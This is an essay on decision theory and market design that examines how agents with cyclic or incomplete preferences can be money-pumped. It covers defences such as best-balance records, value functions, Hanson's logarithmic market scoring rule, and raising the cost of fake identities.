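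An agent could run this test before each purchase, on its own history plus the proposed purchase. It would have to keep the prices and quantities from every purchase. The number of possible cycles grows very quickly as purchases are added, and Kader calculates that twenty-five purchases have about 1.18 trillion possible cycles of length ten alone. Averaging the loss over every cycle is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for large records. Kader estimates the average by sampling, which took seconds for the 396 households with inconsistent choices in a set of supermarket data. An agent guarding against exploitation can skip the average and look for the worst cycle, which an existing graph algorithm can find.

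If the agent has a single money value for every basket, it doesn't need to search for cycles at all. Let v(x) be the value of basket x and p the prices on a given day, so that p·x is what the basket costs. Suppose the agent always buys the basket with the largest v(x) − p·x. Then if it buys x when it could have had y,

p·(x − y) ≤ v(x) − v(y).

The left side is what an exploiter could collect for the upgrade from y to x. The right sides add up to zero around any cycle, because each basket's value is added once and subtracted once, so the exploiter's total cannot be more than zero. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) shows that, conversely, if a set of purchases contains no money pump, some valuation of this kind could explain all of them.

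### An exploiter who renames the goods

An exploiter facing a best-balance record gains nothing by renaming itself, but it can rename what it sells. To complete the first lap, it offers A as "A2". The record has no entry for A2, so the agent pays $1 and has $97 left. On the next lap the exploiter sells C2, B2 and A3. After k laps the agent has held 3k + 1 names, so the limit on its loss is 3k dollars, which is the amount the exploiter has taken. The proof is still correct, but n now counts names, so it grows as fast as the exploiter can invent them.

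The agent can defend itself by asking why it prefers A2 to B. If it does so for the same features that made it prefer A, it can record both under one entry. Gustafsson's Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference is a similar test. It counts two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. Gustafsson uses it to stop people from explaining away cyclic preferences by describing outcomes in ever finer detail. A and A2 would share an entry under this test because they differ only in their labels.

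The exploiter can also make a small but real change, such as tying a ribbon on A. If the agent values the ribbon at one cent, it is not indifferent between A with the ribbon and A without it, so A with a ribbon is a new item by Gustafsson's test. The agent should still use its $100 entry for A. It can subtract one cent for the ribbon and refuse A with a ribbon if it would be left with less than $99.99. To do this, it needs a value for the difference, as with the gram of flour.

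An agent can keep its cyclic preferences among three kinds of good and assign values only to the variations within each kind, so that n is the number of kinds. The difficulty is deciding where one kind ends and another begins. In the sugar example, any line between kinds will separate two cups that the coffee drinker cannot tell apart.

A valuation covers new combinations as they appear, including small changes in goods or quantities that a list of names would miss. If the agent extends its valuation to everything it might hold, it can set prices from its current holdings without consulting its history.

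### When the agent needs no record

A fixed, consistent ranking stops the pump without any memory. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of three pizza toppings, which can be ranked in six ways. Any of the six would keep the agent from paying to trade its way back to the topping it started with. The ranking has to cover everything the agent holds, including money, because the agent that accepted 40 cents for each step down had a consistent ranking of items and still lost money.

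An agent with a preference cycle over A, B and C must give up at least one of its three preferences to adopt a ranking. Three of the six possible rankings keep two of the preferences, and the other three keep only one. If the agent ranks A above B and B above C, it stays with A and loses no money, but it no longer swaps A for C, which it would have paid $1 to do.

A best-balance record lets the agent act on all three preferences until the next trade would complete a cycle. The drawback is that where it stops depends on where it starts. For example, it stops at B if it starts from A, but at C if it starts from B. An owner who knows which preference matters least would do better to drop that preference and use a ranking. The record is more useful to an owner who can't decide, or who doesn't know that the agent's preferences are cyclic.

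Agents with missing preferences but no cycles are in an easier position. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that nobody can force such an agent through a money pump if it knows what each choice leads to, even if it takes each decision as it comes. It can still end up with a loss by choosing arbitrarily, as with the egg and the album. To prevent this, the paper has the agent avoid plans that were worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point, which requires some memory. The agent could also fill in its missing preferences, since by a theorem the paper cites, preferences without cycles can always be extended to a complete, consistent ranking. *Choices without preferences*, a paper in *Psychological Review*, identifies two similar methods for people, who can favour what they already have or choose arbitrarily but consistently.

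If new identities cost money, the agent can also do without a record of past holdings by capping its losses to each partner below the price of a new identity. But this protects the agent only by making exploitation unprofitable. Three honest dealers who already have identities can still trade it around a cycle until its losses to each reach the cap. With a best-balance record, the agent would refuse the third swap of the first cycle.

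## Judging whether it is rational to refuse a trade because of past holdings

An agent that follows the best-balance rule sometimes turns down an item it wants, only because it once held that item with more money. Some philosophers think this is irrational. Their objection shows what the agent gives up by following the rule, and it also matters for how much a split pump can prove about the agent's preferences.

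### The sunk-cost objection

The objection rests on a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. A decision tree is a diagram of every choice the agent may face, with a branch for each option. According to the principle, whether an option is rational at some point in the tree depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach from there.

The agent that began with A and $100 now holds B and $98, and someone offers it A in exchange for B and $1. It prefers the result of trading, (A, $97), to keeping (B, $98). It cannot get back to (A, $100), so under the principle it should ignore that holding when it chooses. Gustafsson regards the lost chance to keep A for free as a sunk cost. An agent that refuses the trade is like a man who has lost his umbrella and stands in the rain rather than buy another, because he has already paid for one.

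Gustafsson argues that paying for something is irrational if you can still keep it for free, but not necessarily irrational once you can no longer have it for free. He blames the agent's cyclic preferences rather than its last trade.

In forum replies to *There are no coherence theorems*, Gustafsson wrote that he does not doubt agents can remember what they turned down. He objects that this memory gives them no reason to rule out any option when they choose, so a better memory would not answer him.

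The principle does let an agent use its past as evidence about the future. An agent that has gone from A to C to B may suspect that someone will soon offer it C for A again. If it expects thirty-two more laps and expects to accept every trade, then taking A now means ending with A and $1, and it would rather keep B and $98. This reason to refuse has nothing to do with sunk costs, because the later laps are still to come. But the reason disappears if the agent knows this is the last offer it will ever get. The best-balance rule makes it refuse even then, and the dispute is over whether that refusal is rational.

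### Two defences of the refusal

Resolute choice means sticking to a plan even when you would choose differently if you had never adopted it. The best-balance rule works like such a standing plan. Gustafsson distinguishes six forms of resolute choice, two of which could justify refusing a trade because of a past holding, and rejects all six.

On what Gustafsson calls the Counter-Preferential Approach, the agent follows its plan even though it would prefer not to. Gustafsson thinks this is plainly irrational, since an agent's preferences should already cover everything it cares about. A defender can reply that the agent does better with the plan than without one. In the example, it keeps B and $98, whereas an agent with no rule goes round thirty-three times and ends up with A and $1. Gustafsson grants that this may be a compelling reason when the agent adopts the plan. By the third trade,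 however, the alternative to following the plan is A and $97, which the agent prefers to B and $98.

The Fine-Grained Approach avoids this problem by including the agent's past in the description of each option. The agent then chooses between "A and $97, having been pumped" and "B and $98, not having been pumped". It may prefer the second, in which case refusing the trade no longer goes against its preferences.

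An example from Mark Machina, which Gustafsson discusses, gives this approach some support. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. This preference seems to depend on a branch the mother can no longer reach, where Benjamin won. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. The mother's preference is therefore about what she can still bring about.

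Gustafsson sees nothing comparable in a money pump. Someone with A and $97 has the same item and the same money however they came by them, and he thinks it irrational to mind having been pumped for its own sake. That seems right for an owner who cares only about goods and cash. But plenty of people mind being exploited, and Gustafsson has to restrict what a rational agent may care about in order to call them irrational. He acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory, which sets no such limits.

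### Adopting the rule in advance

Economists proved in 2001 that behaviour can break all the standard consistency conditions and still be invulnerable to money pumps, even when it also meets a requirement of "maximal opportunism". They had to add two further conditions to guarantee choices that fit a consistent ranking. Avoiding money pumps therefore doesn't by itself make an agent consistent. For example, an agent with a best-balance record still has cyclic preferences, but it never pays to get back an item it has already held.

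Gustafsson addresses this gap in the same forum replies. He explains that the pump relies on Decision-Tree Separability, and that a separate defence of that principle excludes rules based on the past. He also points out that wanting to avoid pumps cannot by itself justify such a rule, because an agent could avoid them by changing its preferences instead. An owner who adopts the rule therefore needs a reason to keep the preferences as they are.

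An owner could choose the rule before the agent's first trade. At that point every holding in the tree is still reachable, including A with $100, so Decision-Tree Separability does not require the owner to ignore any of them. If the owner expects thirty-three laps, the choice is between an agent that ends with A and $1 and one that ends with B and $98.

Gustafsson considers agents that bind themselves in this way and compares them to Odysseus, who could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied. He raises three objections to the claim that a plan rescues cyclic preferences from the money pump argument. Adopting a plan does not normally remove the ability to depart from it. Being able to bind yourself is also an extra option, so an agent that has it faces a different problem from one that doesn't. And the drawbacks of binding yourself might outweigh the benefits. These are good objections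 to that claim, but they have much less force against an owner who is writing software. If every trade has to pass a check before it goes through, the agent cannot depart from the rule, and the check takes little work to build.

*There are no coherence theorems* draws a related distinction between what rationality requires of an agent and what a sufficiently advanced artificial agent will do. Gustafsson replied that he saw no reason to hold artificial agents to a different standard. An owner who agrees with him about the standard can still install the check.

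Both sides accept that the agent at the third trade prefers A and $97 to B and $98, and that an agent which refuses cannot be pumped. They disagree about whether to judge the single refusal or the rule that produced it. Rabinowicz judges the single refusal. He holds that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but that rationality does not require resoluteness, because the rationality of an action is a local rather than a global matter.

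Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that the standard requirements serve an agent's ends only if the agent wants its choice dispositions to be stable over time and across contexts. The best-balance rule gives up some of that stability, since two agents that both hold B and $98 may respond differently to the same offer. An owner who has to predict or audit the agent's trades may therefore have a reason to prefer a fixed ranking.

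### What a split pump proves

For a money pump to show that an agent is irrational, Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality. He says he is defending money pump arguments, not money pumps as effective ways to exploit people. He is untroubled by evidence that real people don't let themselves be pumped for long. He thinks that those who escape by revising their preferences have learned the lesson.

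A split pump seems to fail this requirement. The owner knows that Pat, Quinn and Ray have the same owner, but the agent does not, so the loss might be due to the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences. If so, splitting the pump makes it weaker as proof that the preferences are irrational, even though it makes the pump more effective against an agent that keeps a separate history for each partner.

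One reply is that the agent needs to know only which offers will come, not who is behind them. Suppose two agents both know that they will be offered C for A, then B for C, then A for B, at $1 each. Only one knows that a single person owns all three accounts making the offers. Both agents face the same offers and outcomes, so their decision trees are the same, and if they have the same preferences, they have the same reasons to accept or refuse. A suggestion by Briggs, which Gustafsson mentions, supports this reply. It allows the exploiter to know things the agent does not, as long as the exploiter behaves as the agent expects.

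The reply is correct about agents that already know the offers. Most agents have to predict them, and knowing who owns the accounts can help. Suppose the agent has C and $99, and Quinn offers it B for $1. If nobody will offer it A afterwards, it should accept, because it prefers B to C. But if Ray is certain to offer A for another $1, and the agent is certain to accept, buying B would leave it with A and $97. It likes that less than C and $99, so it should refuse Quinn. The right choice therefore depends on how likely Ray's offer is. The agent may have no reason to expect an offer from Ray if he is a stranger to Quinn, but the offer is almost certain if they share an owner who is running a pump.

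Hidden ownership therefore weakens the argument only when it keeps the agent from foreseeing the offers. If Pat, Quinn and Ray publish their offers in advance, the argument is as strong with three accounts as with one. It is weakened in the same way when a single dealer conceals the next offer, as the dean does when he only hints at another contract. The best-balance rule works in all these cases because it doesn't require the agent to predict anything.

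### A vendor with nothing to hide

The argument also works when the trader means well. Dougherty describes Jones, who prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has a pint of vanilla. A vendor, Mr Whippee, says he will offer her strawberry for her vanilla and any sum she chooses, then chocolate for the strawberry, then vanilla for the chocolate, and then start again. Dougherty suggests imagining him as a kindly old man who wants people to have the ice cream they like and asks for money only as a token. If Jones acts on her preferences, she still ends up with her pint of vanilla and less money.

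The sum has to stay the same on each round. Otherwise Jones could pay $1, then 50 cents, then 25 cents, and so on, and never lose as much as $2 in total.

Jones has heard the whole plan, so it seems she can refuse the first trade. Dougherty changes the example to answer this objection. Jones now starts with one pint of each flavour, Mr Whippee will offer all three swaps whatever she answers, and her preferences between flavours don't depend on how many pints she has. Whatever she does about the other two swaps, she prefers to give up a pint of vanilla and a little money for a pint of strawberry, so she accepts the first. The same reasoning applies to the other swaps, so she accepts all three without having to predict her own behaviour.

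This reasoning assumes that none of her decisions affects the others. Dougherty notes that the assumption holds if her preferences stay fixed and she bases her choices only on them. An agent with a best-balance record also bases its choices on that record. Suppose the first swap costs $1 and the others are free. If the agent accepts the first two, it refuses the third, which would return it to one pint of each flavour with $99 instead of $100. If it refuses the first swap, it accepts the third. Because its third decision depends on its first, Dougherty's argument does not apply to it.

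### The Upfront Money Pump

Foresight protects an agent from the ordinary pump, provided that refusing an offer ends the dealing. With three offers to come, the agent can see that it would accept the last one and return to A, so it stops at C after one trade. An agent that knows the number of offers makes at most one trade, however many times the exploiter plans to cycle through the same three items.

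Rabinowicz's earlier pump works on an agent with foresight by repeating any offer the agent refuses. But it assumes that the agent trusts itself to choose rationally later even if it has just chosen irrationally, which is open to doubt. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* presents the Upfront Money Pump, which avoids this assumption because accepting any of its three offers ends the dealing. The table shows each offer to an agent that starts with A and $100.

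| Offer | Holding if the agent accepts | Agent without a record | Agent with a best-balance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 and keep A | (A, $99) | accepts, since it would otherwise end with B | refuses, since it has held A with $100 |
| B for A, no charge | (B, $100) | would accept, since it would otherwise end with C | accepts, for the same reason |
| C for A, no charge | (C, $100) | would accept | would accept, but never gets this far |

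The proof that the agent without a record must pay assumes only that the agent modestly trusts its own rationality. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. The agent would then still trust itself when the second offer came. If refusing that offer were rational too, the agent would expect to take C at the third offer, but it prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer is irrational. It would therefore take B. But it prefers A and $99 to B and $100, so refusing the first offer was irrational.

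An agent that treats each offer as if it were the last does better here. It doesn't want to pay for the A it already has, or to swap A for B, so it waits and gets C for free.

An agent that looks ahead saves $1 by keeping a best-balance record, but it ends with B when it would rather have had A and $99. Gustafsson argues that the sunk-cost objection applies even when the agent refuses the first offer, before it has spent anything. The agent knows that it will not keep A for free, so on this view it should already treat the loss of A as a sunk cost, and it should pay. The best-balance rule will please an owner who cares about the bank balance, but not one who shares the agent's preference for A over B.

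A resolute agent that planned to refuse everything would do better than either agent in the table, because it would still have A and $100. The broader rule in *There are no coherence theorems* gives the same result. After turning down A and $99, the agent is not allowed to choose B, which it likes less than that option, and after turning down B, it is not allowed to choose C. It therefore keeps A and all its money, and goes against only its final preference for C over A. But in the ordinary pump, the same rule can leave the agent with no permitted choice.

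The rule saves the agent far more money in the million-dollar version of the pump. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* describes a rich agent whose preferences hold as long as the item it prefers costs only one cent more. The exploiter first offers to let the agent keep A for $1,000,000.02, then offers B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00. The offers continue in this order, each a cent cheaper, down to C for one cent. An agent without a record accepts the first offer and pays just over a million dollars. An agent with a best-balance record can see that it will refuse every offer to keep A and will be able to buy B for two cents at the second-to-last offer, so it refuses everything before that and loses only two cents.

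*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) applies the upfront structure to agents without cyclic preferences. These agents rank their options consistently at every moment, but they prefer bets with known odds. Such an agent might face two urns of red and black balls, one known to be half red and the other a mystery. It holds a ticket that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the known urn is red, which it prefers to the same ticket for the mystery urn. It can pay a small sum now to end the dealing. Otherwise, someone will tell it whether the balls drawn from the two urns match in colour, then offer to swap its ticket for a mystery-urn ticket plus a small bonus.

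Once the agent knows whether the balls match, its own ticket becomes a bet on the mystery urn. If they match, it wins when the mystery ball is red, and if they differ, it wins when the mystery ball is black. It has no reason to expect one colour more than the other, so it will take the bonus and swap. Because it foresees this, it pays now to avoid the swap.

Elga and Gustafsson assume that the agent is fully informed about the choices it faces. They acknowledge that anyone who infers irrationality from such a loss still has many objections to answer. With a best-balance record, the agent would refuse to pay, since it already has the same ticket and more money. It would then swap tickets, collect the bonus, and end up betting on the urn it had wanted to avoid.

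## Setting prices from total holdings

An agent can stop a split money pump without keeping any history if it gives every holding a single value and accepts only trades that raise that value. The best-balance rule leaves the preference cycle in place and contains it with a record, whereas a single value removes the cycle. Write V(h) for the value of a holding h, which includes the agent's money as well as its item. If a series of trades takes the agent from h₀ to h₁ and so on up to hₙ, the changes in value add up to

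[V(h₁) − V(h₀)] + [V(h₂) − V(h₁)] + … + [V(hₙ) − V(hₙ₋₁)] = V(hₙ) − V(h₀).

The values in between cancel, as the basket values did around a cycle of purchases, so the total depends only on the agent's first and last holdings, regardless of which partners it traded with. Each trade raises V, and holding the same item with less money has a lower V, so the agent cannot come back to an item with less money than before.

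Suppose the agent values A at $2, B at $1 and C at nothing, and values its total holdings by adding its money to the worth of the item it has. It starts with C and $100, a total of $100. Quinn sells it B for C plus 90 cents, and Ray sells it A for B plus 90 cents, which leaves it with A and $98.20, a total of $100.20. To complete the circle, Pat has to get the agent to trade A for C, which it will do only if Pat adds more than $2. If Pat adds $2.10, the agent ends with C and $100.30, 30 cents more than it started with.

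### Why a safe agent already has a value function

If an agent decides from its current holding alone and nobody can pump it, it must already be acting as if it had some V. This follows from a theorem in *All AMMs are CFMMs. All DeFi markets have invariants* (Lee, 2023) about trading programs on blockchains, which are public ledgers that anyone can send trades to. Lee proved that no series of trades can take such a program to a strictly worse position if and only if it has an "increasing invariant", a function that trades never lower and that is always higher for a better position. The "only if" half assumes that the program accepts gifts and meets a continuity condition, which holds automatically when balances are in whole cents.

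The function is easy to build for an agent with a finite number of possible holdings. Let V(h) be the number of holdings from which some series of trades and gifts leads to h, counting h itself. If the agent would trade h for k, everything that leads to h also leads to k, so V(k) is at least as large as V(h). If k is the same item as h with less money, a gift of money leads from k to h, so everything counted for k is also counted for h. If the agent is also safe, nothing leads from h to k, so h counts towards V(h) but not towards V(k). V is therefore higher for the holding with more money.

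### Hanson's market maker

Market makers that quote prices to anonymous customers have had to solve this problem in practice. In a prediction market, people trade shares that each pay $1 if a particular outcome happens. An automated market maker is a program that always offers to buy or sell these shares, at prices it calculates with a formula. The best-known formula is the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003), the program keeps one list of its net sales so far, regardless of who the buyers were.

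Let qᵢ be the number of shares sold in outcome i. The rule uses the cost function

C(q) = b ln Σ exp(qᵢ/b),

where b controls how slowly prices move. A customer who buys the bundle r pays C(q + r) − C(q), and a customer who sells receives money by the same formula. The price of a very small purchase of outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes, so the prices always add up to $1.

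With b = 100, two outcomes, Yes and No, and nothing sold yet, each share starts at 50 cents. The table compares one identity that buys 50 Yes shares with two that buy 25 each.

| Buyer | Yes shares sold, before and after | C, before and after | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One identity | 0, 50 | 69.315, 97.408 | $28.09 |
| Pat, buying first | 0, 25 | 69.315, 82.594 | $13.28 |
| Quinn, buying second | 25, 50 | 82.594, 97.408 | $14.81 |

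Pat and Quinn together pay $28.09, the same as the single buyer. Quinn pays more than Pat because Pat's purchase raised the price to 56 cents, but Pat would have paid the same as Quinn for a second batch. If anyone then sells 50 Yes shares back, in one sale or in fifty, the market maker pays out $28.09 and returns to its starting position.

### From path independence to a cost function

Path independence means that the total cost of moving from one set of holdings to another is the same for every sequence of trades between them. Hanson's rule has this property by construction. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010) proved in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* that any market maker with this property must price from some cost function, even if its designer didn't have one in mind.

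They write Cost(r | r₁, …, rₜ) for the price of bundle r after earlier customers have bought r₁ to rₜ. In principle, this price could depend on every detail of the earlier purchases. Path independence requires that, after any history H, a customer who splits a purchase into r′ and then r″ pays the same total:

Cost(r′ + r″ | H) = Cost(r′ | H) + Cost(r″ | H, r′).

The theorem says that there is then a function C for which

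Cost(rₜ | r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) = C(r₁ + … + rₜ) − C(r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁).

To see why, let C(r) be the price of r before anyone has bought anything. When there are no earlier purchases, path independence gives C(r₁ + r₂) = C(r₁) + Cost(r₂ | r₁), so the second purchase costs C(r₁ + r₂) − C(r₁). Repeating this step for each later purchase gives the general formula. The price of a new purchase therefore depends on the sum of the earlier purchases, but not on their order or individual sizes.

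Some markets swap assets directly, without cash, usually through a constant function market maker. This program accepts a trade if the trade leaves some function of the program's reserves unchanged. Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, uses the product of the two reserves. If it holds 100 units each of X and Y, the product is 10,000. A trader who puts in 25 X can take out 20 Y, because 125 × 80 is also 10,000. If the trader instead puts in 10 X and then 15 X under another name, they get 9.09 Y and then 10.91 Y, which is still 20 Y in total. *Improved Price Oracles* (Angeris and Chitra, 2020) gives conditions under which no set of trades can drain the reserves of such a program.

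Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2023), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets*, derived this design from general requirements. They assume that the market maker is path-independent, that it will exchange any bundle for some amount of any other, and that it never offers a trade that is plainly worse for the customer than another on offer. Given its starting reserves, any market maker that meets these requirements is a constant function market maker. If the rate also gets worse for someone who repeats the same trade, they can convert the market maker into a prediction market with a cost function, and back again. They also define a strong form of path independence, under which two histories with the same total must lead to the same offers. *The Geometry of Constant Function Market Makers* (2023) notes that a fixed set of reachable reserves is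 enough to describe a path-independent market maker, without its trading history.

### The value behind the prices

Hanson's market maker can also be seen as an agent that guards a V. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2012) describes market makers that set each price so that a trade leaves their expected utility unchanged. Utility is a number for how good an amount of money is, and expected utility is its probability-weighted average over the outcomes.

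Hanson's rule corresponds to the utility function −exp(−m/b) for an amount of money m. Let m₁ be the market maker's overall gain if Yes happens and m₂ its gain if No happens, with a negative number for a loss. Both start at zero. If the two outcomes are equally likely, constant expected utility means that

½ exp(−m₁/b) + ½ exp(−m₂/b) = 1

after every trade. Each gain is the cash collected minus the shares to pay out, and solving for the cash gives Hanson's cost function, apart from a constant.

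The equation also limits the market maker's loss. Neither term can be negative, so neither can exceed 1. This means exp(−m₁/b) is at most 2, so m₁ is at least −b ln 2. With b = 100, the market maker can never lose more than $69.31, however many shares it sells and whoever buys them. With N outcomes, the limit is b ln N.

### A separate state for each partner

Suppose the operator instead keeps a separate list of sales for each customer, so the price starts at 50 cents for each new name. An exploiter knows that Yes will happen and wants 5,000 Yes shares, which will pay $5,000. The table shows how much the market maker loses for different numbers of names.

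| Names | Shares per name | Loss with separate states | Loss with one shared state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | $69.31 | $69.31 |
| 10 | 500 | $686.43 | $69.31 |
| 100 | 50 | $2,190.70 | $69.31 |
| 5,000 | 1 | $2,493.75 | $69.31 |

A trader using ten names pays $431.36 under each for shares that will be worth $500, so the market maker loses $68.64 ten times. The operator is using the same formula as before, but applying it separately to each name's sales. The loss on each separate list therefore stays within its limit of $69.31, but the limit for the whole market maker is now $69.31 times the number of names, just as a loss cap of F dollars per partner allows a total loss of N × F.

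This example works only if the exploiter knows something about the outcome, unlike the pump that Pat, Quinn and Ray run. With separate lists, an agent can also lose money to someone who knows nothing about the outcome. Suppose Pat has bought 50 Yes shares, so the price on his own list is 62 cents, while newcomers are still quoted 50. He opens an account as Quinn, buys 25 shares there for $13.28, and sells 25 as Pat for $14.81. He still has 50 shares in total and is $1.53 richer, whatever the outcome. *A2MM* (2021), a paper on cryptocurrency exchanges, notes that path independence removes the incentive to split a trade only when the whole trade takes place in a single market, so splitting it between markets can still be profitable.

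Hanson considers running several market makers, each covering some of the questions, because one may not be able to compute prices for everything. Customers can profit when the market makers' prices differ, but their total profit cannot exceed the sum of the market makers' loss limits. That limit is tolerable when the operator decides how many market makers to run. If each customer gets a separate state, however, every new account in effect adds another market maker and raises the limit.

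### What the agent gives up

The agent in the running example would pay $1 for each swap around its cycle, or $3 in all. Differences in V around a cycle always add up to zero, so the owner has to reduce the agent's preferences by a total of $3. Taking the full $3 from the preference for C over A gives the values used earlier, with A worth $2 more than C. Taking $1 from each preference makes the three items equal in value, so the agent never pays to swap one for another.

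Either way, the agent stops acting on its cyclic preferences, as money-pump arguments require. A value function, like any fixed ranking, therefore rules out some swaps that the owner wanted.

### When a value function still loses money

A value function has to cover the total holding, not each good separately. A market maker that charges a flat 40 cents for a share in either outcome has the cost function 0.4(q₁ + q₂), which is path-independent and so refunds every round trip. But anyone can buy one Yes share and one No share for 80 cents, and the pair is certain to pay $1. An agent makes the same mistake if it values a pair of shoes at $100 but sells each shoe separately for $40. A partner can buy both shoes for $80 and sell them back as a pair for $99. *Non-Convex Market Makers* (Cotton, 2026) distinguishes refunding round trips, which any cost function does, from preventing a sure profit,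 which also requires that the average price of every possible trade lie within the range of what the shares could pay.

V also has to stay the same between trades, or change only for reasons that partners cannot control. Suppose a program makes a new estimate of A's value for each offer, and its estimates vary between $9 and $11. A partner can ask repeatedly until it gets a low estimate, buy A for $9.50, then sell it back for $10.50 when the estimate is high. Hanson warns that a market maker using approximate probabilities could become a money pump in this way, if traders find a pattern in its errors. He describes a cautious policy in which the market maker accepts bets only on probabilities it can compute exactly, though this could rule out most of the trades people want. An agent could instead buy only below its lowest estimate and sell only above its highest.

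Even rounding can break path independence. At 50 cents a share, 0.005 of a share costs a quarter of a cent. If the program rounds to the nearest cent, the buyer pays nothing and can get a whole share free by making 200 such purchases. Rounding every charge up and every payment down prevents this.

Fresh identities create another problem when partners trade on credit. Suppose Pat buys 50 Yes shares and owes $28.09, and then Quinn buys 50 No shares and owes $21.91. If Yes wins, Pat collects $21.91 after paying his debt, and Quinn disappears without paying. If No wins, Quinn collects $28.09 and Pat disappears. Someone who owns both accounts profits either way, even though the market maker uses a single shared state. Hanson calls this "heads I win, tails I'm bankrupt", and proposes checking that each user's assets can cover the bet whatever happens. An agent that counts a stranger's promise in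 V at face value can be exploited in the same way.

### Traders who know more

V can be consistent and still be wrong about what things are worth. If the agent values a painting at $500 and the seller knows it is a forgery, the agent will still pay $499. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a market maker that adjusts its prices to address this problem. When people buy, the price is probably too low, so each purchase raises it. The operator still expects to lose some money to people who know more, and accepts that loss in exchange for learning what they know.

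An agent that trades many units of the same good also needs to lower its value for each further unit it buys. If it values every painting by the same artist at $500, a forger can sell it a hundred, but a falling value would soon stop the sales. According to *Axioms for Constant Function Market Makers* (2022), Hanson's rule approaches one with fixed prices as b grows, and its loss limit of b ln 2 grows without bound.

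A path-independent market maker cannot recover these losses from its other customers. As Cotton explains, it refunds every round trip, so it earns nothing from traders who know no more than it does. The usual solution is to charge a fee of f per share, so that customers buy at m + f and sell at m − f when the market price is m. A one-cent fee turns the round trip of 50 shares into a $1 profit for the market maker.

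The fee breaks strict path independence, but in a harmless direction. Lee quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, as saying that "any deviations from path independence are always in the market maker's favor". With Uniswap's 0.3% fee, a trader who puts 25 X into the pool of 100 X and 100 Y and then swaps back all the Y received gets only 24.88 X. The missing 0.12 X stays in the pool, and the product of the reserves never falls. An agent that accepts only trades that raise V by some minimum amount has the same protection.

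### Choosing the function

Path independence implies that a function exists but doesn't determine which one. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) restates a general recipe in which any strictly convex function, one that curves upwards everywhere, produces a cost function that meets the standard requirements. Even after choosing Hanson's rule, the operator still has to set b.

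| b | Most the market maker can lose | Cost of the first 50 Yes shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6.93 | $43.14 |
| 100 | $69.31 | $28.09 |
| 1,000 | $693.15 | $25.31 |

A small b limits the operator's loss but makes trading expensive for honest customers, who pay an average of 86 cents a share in the first row. With a large b, the price stays near 50 cents, but the operator can lose more. Abernethy and colleagues proved that, for every cost function they consider, guaranteeing slower price movement requires accepting a larger worst-case loss.

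The operator can't avoid this choice by finding a better formula, either. Chen and Pennock proved that if two symmetric, smooth cost functions have the same loss limit, neither has prices that move more slowly than the other's in every situation. Hanson's rule allows larger trades when the outcomes look about equally likely, while a market maker with logarithmic utility does better when one outcome is nearly certain, so the operator has to decide which situation matters more.

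## Making identities costly or traceable

Using many names defeats a per-partner history only if names are free and the agent cannot tell which ones belong together. To keep a history or loss cap for each partner, the agent's owner can try to change either condition. If each name costs enough, an exploiter loses money on every one it creates. If the agent can trace each name to the party behind it, it can keep one history per party instead of one per name.

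### When another name pays for itself

Suppose the agent can lose at most F to any one identity, and an identity costs c to create. With N identities the exploiter gains at most

N(F − c),

so splitting the pump pays only if F is greater than c.

With the earlier cap of $10 per name, and each name costing 26 cents, the exploiter spends 78 cents on Pat, Quinn and Ray and takes $30. To remove the profit, the agent would have to lower the cap to 26 cents. It could then never pay an honest supplier the $1 it is willing to pay for a single swap.

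F also has to be the limit for the whole life of the identity. If the limit resets every month, a counterparty can earn 12F in a year under one identity.

A more serious weakness of the condition is that an exploiter can use the same name against many agents. If it finds v victims with the same cap, it earns vF from each name, and the agent is safe only if F is below c/v. At F = 20 cents and c = 26 cents, the exploiter loses 6 cents on a name it uses against one agent but makes 14 cents on a name it uses against two. The owner cannot control how many other agents the exploiter reaches. The agent can avoid this problem by charging each new partner itself, because the exploiter then has to pay again for every victim.

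### What fake accounts cost

Many websites require a new user to enter a code sent to a phone number. Vendors sell these codes to people who want accounts in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The table gives average prices for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

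| Country | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high account prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Identity checks can therefore raise c substantially, but only if the agent requires them. On a platform that hides where an account was registered, an 8-cent Russian account works as well as a Japanese one, so c is the price of the cheapest identity the agent will accept.

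An account can also cost more than the list price, because some codes don't work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% with another. If buyers pay for failures too, a 26-cent code that works 21% of the time costs about $1.24 per account, which is still far below a $10 cap.

More often, the list price is too high, because one phone number can support several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, worked out how much this saves. If a number costs r and supports m accounts, and each account costs a further s to set up, the average cost of an account falls from r + s to

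r/m + s.

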